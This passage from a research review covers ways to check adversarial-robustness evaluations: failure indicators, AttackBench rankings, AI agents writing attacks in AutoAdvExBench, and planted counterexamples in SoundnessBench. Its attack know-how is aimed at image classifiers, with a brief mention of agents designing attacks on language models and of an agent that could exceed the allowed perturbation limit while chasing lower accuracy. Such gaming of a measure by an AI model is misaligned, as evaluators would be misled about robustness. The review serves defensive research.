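Pintor and colleagues also ran AutoPGD on six models from leading venues, five of which were on RobustBench. I6 flagged all six. The unbounded attack failed on all ten images they tried for one model and on two to five for each of the others. They call all six evaluations unreliable, but the evidence doesn't fully support this, because an unbounded attack can get stuck in a flat region far outside the epsilon-ball, where the ordinary attack never goes. They also did not produce an attack that lowered any of the six models' accuracy,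 so I6 is better treated as a reason to try another loss.

The indicators take little computation. I3, I4 and I5 use data that the attack produces anyway, and the other three need only about ten images. I2 takes about 1,000 runs of the network, whereas building the two-class models for a standard binarization test takes about 510,000. The indicators also give a likely reason for the attack's failure and a way to fix it, while a binarization test score shows only that the attack is missing adversarial examples.

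The indicators from Pintor and colleagues detect only the six failures they were built for, and Pintor and colleagues warn that an evaluation isn't proven sound just because no indicator flags a problem. Suppose an attack can aim for any of nine incorrect classes and converges smoothly toward one that it can't reach within the perturbation limit, although it could reach another. The indicators would probably miss this, because the attack's gradients are fine, its loss has settled, and it succeeds when the perturbation is unbounded. The binarization test would miss it too, because it has only one incorrect class. However, the test can catch failures that nobody has described yet, since it measures whether the attack finds an adversarial example known to exist, regardless of why the attack fails.

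Developers have started to build such checks into their tools. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness or zero gradients. Talluri (2026) presents a larger toolkit, *AUTO-ART*, which screens for gradient masking before it runs any compute-heavy attack, and reports that the screen was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure does not measure how many masked models the screen missed.

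### Ranking attack implementations

An evaluation can also go wrong because it uses a poor reimplementation of a good attack. AttackBench, a benchmark from Cinà and colleagues, compares 102 attack implementations under equal conditions. It tests them on nine networks and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet.

AttackBench gives every attack the same budget of forward passes and gradient computations, which it counts with code wrapped around each network. It then plots the network's accuracy under each attack against the size of the change to the input. It combines the results of all the attacks into a best-known curve for the network and scores each attack based on the area between its own curve and the best-known one. A score of 1 means the two curves coincide. The final ranking uses each attack's average score over all networks.

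AutoPGD, which AttackBench lists as APGD, is among the best attacks overall, but its score on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the implementation. The version in the AdvLib library scores 90.9%, while the one in ART scores 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. The statement "we used AutoPGD" may therefore not be enough for readers to judge how strong the attack was.

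Most evaluators only need to look up the ranking to do this check. Someone who adds a new attack has to run only that attack, because the earlier results stay valid.

An attack's good rank is weak evidence of how well it will work against a new defence. The ranking comes from nine networks, and a new defence may obstruct attacks in a way that none of those networks does. The best-known curve is an upper bound on true robustness, since all 102 attacks may miss the same adversarial examples. A binarization test avoids this uncertainty because the evaluator knows that an adversarial example exists.

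AttackBench can hide a bug that I3 detects, in which an attack finds a successful adversarial image but returns one that fails. AttackBench saves the best image the attack finds within the budget, regardless of which image the attack returns. An implementation with this bug can therefore rank well, but it will overstate robustness when someone runs it directly from the library.

### Attacks written by AI agents

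None of these checks is as conclusive as a stronger attack that breaks the defence, and AI agents have made such attacks easier to write.

*AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent the code of a defence, 1,000 images and a limit on how much each image may be changed. The agent must produce 1,000 adversarial examples. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half its value on clean images. The benchmark has 24 defences from a self-study course and 51 real implementations. The real implementations were found by filtering 612,495 papers and then trying to run the code. Most of the code did not run even after a few hours of manual effort.

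In the March 2025 version, the agents worked in four stages. The best model on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got through them as follows:

| Stage | Real implementations completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class scores | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through the whole defence | 22 |
| Make an attack with a single gradient step work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

Most of the failures happened before any attack began. The agents broke none of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that this version lacks. When the gradients existed but were misleading, the agents never found the right fix. An agent's failure therefore often resulted from old software and had little to do with the defence's robustness.

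Newer models did better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21%, and Claude Opus 4 broke 30% in the final version of the benchmark. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and agents have since become much better at working with unfamiliar code, so current ones can probably break many more. They are unlikely to reach 100%, because the benchmark includes a few variants of adversarial training that do keep more than half their accuracy under attack. Agents can also invent methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

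In the March 2025 experiments, an agent's attempt to break a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the language model. The binarization study used roughly 190 GPU hours per defence. These low prices weaken Zimmermann and colleagues' argument that finding a flaw in an evaluation is far easier than finding an attack that breaks the defence. A reviewer with working code might now reasonably ask an agent to break the defence first and skip the test if the agent succeeds.

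A defence may still be weak if the agent fails to break it. Suppose every real defence in the benchmark were breakable and an agent broke 37% of them, the best combined result in 2025. By Bayes' rule, as with the test score, a failure would multiply the odds that a new defence is robust by only 1/(1 − 0.37), or about 1.6. For an agent that broke 87%, the factor would be 7.7. Designers can also use agents to revise a defence until none of them breaks it. Another failure by the same agents is then very weak evidence that the defence is robust.

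The binarization test is still useful after an agent fails to break a defence, because the evaluator can run it on the agent's best attack. Agents may also reduce the work needed to run the test, since much of that work for an unusual defence is adapting the code. In both cases, a person should check the results with a separate program, because an agent that keeps any change that lowers the measured accuracy could easily end up with an attack that exceeds the permitted limit.

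### Hidden counterexamples for verifiers

Researchers can also use planted answers to test verifiers, the programs that carry out formal verification. Verifiers are complicated and can have bugs. If a verifier reports that a network is safe and no attack finds a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether the proof is right.

This happened at the 2023 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. The verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in one set of problems, and no other participant could find a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

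Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of 26 small networks with 206 known counterexamples, to catch such errors. They had to make the counterexamples hard for PGD to find, because verifiers usually run a quick attack before they attempt a proof, and a counterexample found by that attack would never test the proof itself.

For each network, they drew 20 random inputs with random labels and planted a counterexample near ten of them. At a planted point, every input value has moved by 98% to 100% of epsilon. They then trained the whole network on two goals at once. If b̂ is a planted point, y the correct label and w the wrong label that the network should give it, the first goal is to minimise

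$$\max\{0,\; z_y(\hat b) - z_w(\hat b) + 0.01\} .$$

This is zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. (The published formula takes z_y from the clean input instead, which would not guarantee an error at the planted point.) The lead is small because a larger one makes the counterexample easier to find.

The second goal is ordinary adversarial training around all 20 inputs, which removes the counterexamples that PGD can find. The two goals conflict, and training had trouble converging at first because fitting each new adversarial example undid the progress on earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues solved this by training on the examples from the last 300 rounds together.

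They then attacked each network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. They kept the 206 of 260 planted points near which these attacks found no adversarial example. In two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified input, with epsilon at 0.5 and 0.2 respectively.

Any verifier that declares one of these inputs safe must have a bug. Zhou and colleagues found such errors in three of the four verifiers they tested:

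- **α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT** both gave false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small block of values with its mean. A shared software library assumed that neighbouring blocks never overlap, and produced wrong bounds without any warning when they did. Its developers have fixed the bug.
- **The 2023 version of Marabou** gave false proofs for all ten hidden counterexamples in one network with tanh activations, and for 19 of 20 in two small vision transformers. The cause is still unknown.

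The fourth verifier, PyRAT, made no such error. Even α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026, had a serious bug. Two of the benchmark's designers, Huan Zhang and Keyi Shen, were on the 2025 α,β-CROWN team. Their work exposed a bug in their own software, but a competition that relies on secret counterexamples should not include participants who know them.

The competition's scoring rules show why known counterexamples matter. In 2025, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). A tool that guessed would lose points overall if more than one answer in 16 was wrong. But if tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to produce a counterexample. If no tool could, a false proof earned 10 points like a correct one. Benchmark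 designers who plant a counterexample can expose the false proof themselves.

The 2026 competition kept the same scores but checked counterexamples more strictly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a counterexample now counts against other tools only if, when the organisers run the network, it meets the specification exactly. One that misses the output condition by up to 0.0001 still earns full points for the tool that found it, but does not count against other tools. A planted point with a lead of 0.01 should easily pass the strict check.

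SoundnessBench can reveal a bug in a verifier only when the verifier gives an answer. Many runs ended without one, even though the networks take at most 75 input values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. SoundnessBench would also miss a bug that appears only in large networks. Building a new set takes far more computation than a binarization test of the same size, since each network needs 5,000 rounds of adversarial training.

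The benchmark also shows that a failure by both AutoAttack and a very long run of PGD does not rule out an adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues relied on cryptography to hide adversarial examples, but Zhou and colleagues used ordinary training to hide theirs from strong attacks, although only in small networks. Zhou and colleagues' planted points would be useless in a binarization test, because good and bad attacks would both fail to find them.

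### Canaries in the training data

Jung and Szyller, who test how easily PGD can restore the true labels of mislabelled training images, call these images canaries. To find a model's weakest points, they choose images that an attacker could probably change easily. They first train a reference model on the correct labels. For each image, m(x) is the reference model's score for the true class minus its score for the strongest wrong class. They then estimate how far an attacker could lower this lead:

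$$s(x) = m(x) - \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1 .$$

The last term is epsilon times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is the largest possible change if the model is roughly linear near the image. The images with the lowest s(x) become canaries, and each gets the strongest wrong class as its new label.

The network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues learned the wrong label for 337 of 500 canaries. PGD restored the true label for 307 of those 337, which gives the 91.10% recovery rate. A limit of 4/255, smaller than the full epsilon, was enough for 61.13% of the learned canaries.

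The audit can distinguish defences with similar average attack success rates. MART and TRADES, two other forms of adversarial training, had ordinary attack success rates of 35.49% and 38.65%, but PGD restored the true label for 88.59% of the learned canaries for MART and 64.29% of those for TRADES.

The gap between the 91.10% and the ordinary attack success rate of 36.82% on the same network overstates how much weakness the audit uncovers, because it compares images chosen for being easy to change with ordinary ones. A canary also still looks like its true class, which the network learns to recognise from the rest of the training data, so it is not surprising that a small change undoes the wrong label. When Jung and Szyller chose both the images and the wrong labels at random for TRADES, PGD restored 52.27%, against an ordinary success rate of 38.78%. A fairer comparison would use correctly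 labelled images with equally low values of s(x).

They also audited two defences that come with guarantees. PGD never restored a true label within the guaranteed distance, so the guarantees held, but they were much weaker for canaries. With randomised smoothing, the guaranteed distance averaged 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries.

The audit requires training the defence again with the canaries in place, plus a reference model if the auditor wants to choose the images this way. It can also end up with too few usable canaries, because it counts only those whose wrong labels the model has learned. On ImageNet, models trained with the three forms of adversarial training learned the wrong labels of only 2% to 15% of the canaries.

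The audit cannot show whether the attack is strong enough, because it relies on PGD to restore the labels. If a defence masks its gradients, PGD may fail on both canaries and ordinary images, making the model look robust even at its weakest points. A low recovery rate therefore suggests robustness only if separate evidence shows that PGD works on that defence. A binarization test of the same PGD attack is one way to get that evidence.
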